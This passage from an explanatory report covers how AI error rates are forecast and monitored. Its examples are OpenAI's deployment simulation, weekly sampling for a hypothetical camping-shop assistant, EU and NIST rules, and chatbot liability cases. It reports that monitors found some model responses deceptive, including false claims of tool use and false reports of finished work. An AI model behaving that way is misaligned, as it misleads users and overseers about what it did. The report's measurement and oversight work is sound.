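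Replaying real conversations gives a more realistic test. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. A judge model then grades the new reply. OpenAI removes information that could identify users and includes only users who allow it to use their data.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared such forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. When the rate of a kind of bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. A forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. This supports keeping the shop's trick questions separate from its random sample.

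The forecasts are less accurate about the size of a rate. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked the method by simulating the previous model and comparing the results with that model's real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.5. At that error, a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies would mean a true rate of about 7 or 15, and half the forecasts were off by more. In the same card, OpenAI predicts 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false reports of finished work. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't correct for making many comparisons, so some of the significant changes may be flukes.

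The camping shop could replay last month's refund questions before each release. It would need to restore the stock list and order records as they were when each customer asked, since "Has my refund gone through?" may have a different answer today. Replay can't show how the customer would have responded to the new reply.

### Watching live traffic

After release, the team reads a random sample of answers every week. If it reads 300 refund answers a week and the major error rate is at the limit of 0.1%, about three in four weekly samples will contain no errors, so the team has to combine ten weeks of samples to confirm that the limit still holds. The weekly sample is much better at detecting a sudden rise in errors. If a policy change raises the rate to 1%, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

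The team should decide in advance what it will do when it finds a major error. After a single one, it could switch refund questions to a simpler program that shows the relevant paragraph of the policy word for word. This program can't invent a rule, though it may still choose the wrong paragraph. The shop could reasonably use it from the start and keep the language model for product suggestions.

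Random samples contain few rare errors, so the team also needs to look where errors are likely. OpenAI has models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, and found that these conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. Complaints, repeated questions and refunds that staff later refused would be similar clues for the shop. The team can't use these clues to estimate the overall error rate, because customers who believe a false answer may be satisfied with it.

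OpenAI has also published a rate from live traffic. In samples from a trial before GPT-5.2's general release, automatic monitors judged 1.6% of the reasoning version's responses deceptive. The category includes invented facts and citations, but also false claims about using a tool and answers that sound more confident than the model's reasoning. The rate is neither a lower nor an upper limit on hallucination, because it counts some deception that isn't hallucination and leaves out honest mistakes.

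Measured rates of rare events also depend heavily on definitions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that small differences in how the company measures conversations with signs of mental illness or suicidal thoughts can significantly change the reported numbers. If the camping shop's reviewers start to count missing exceptions as major errors, the error rate may double even though the assistant hasn't changed. They should regrade some old answers under the new definition before comparing the figures.

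### Standards and legal duties

The main American standard, NIST AI 600-1, is voluntary guidance on generative AI published in 2024 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", its term for false content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users. It sets no maximum error rate, but advises organisations to check the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release, and not to judge performance from narrow or anecdotal tests.

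The European Union's AI Act sets a binding accuracy duty, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so providers need to check which date applies to them. An ordinary shopping assistant isn't high-risk, and its provider's main duty under the Act is to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine.

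New EU product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, also cover software. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they could apply if false advice about the stove caused such harm, but not if a customer only lost the price of a tent.

General law already covers much of what the shop's assistant might get wrong. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

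A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal didn't explain how the chatbot worked, but its reasoning would apply equally to a language model.

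Companies that offer general chatbots have had more success in court. The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist the false claim that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. In this report's terms, the output was false but not a misleading error.

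In a Chinese case publicised in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The user sued the company behind the chatbot. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, ruling that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and that the company had taken reasonable precautions, including warnings to users.

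The camping shop's position is closer to Air Canada's. Its assistant would describe the shop's refund rules on the shop's own website, where customers have good reason to believe it. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may not protect the shop. Records of its error limits, tests and corrections would be better evidence that it had taken reasonable care.
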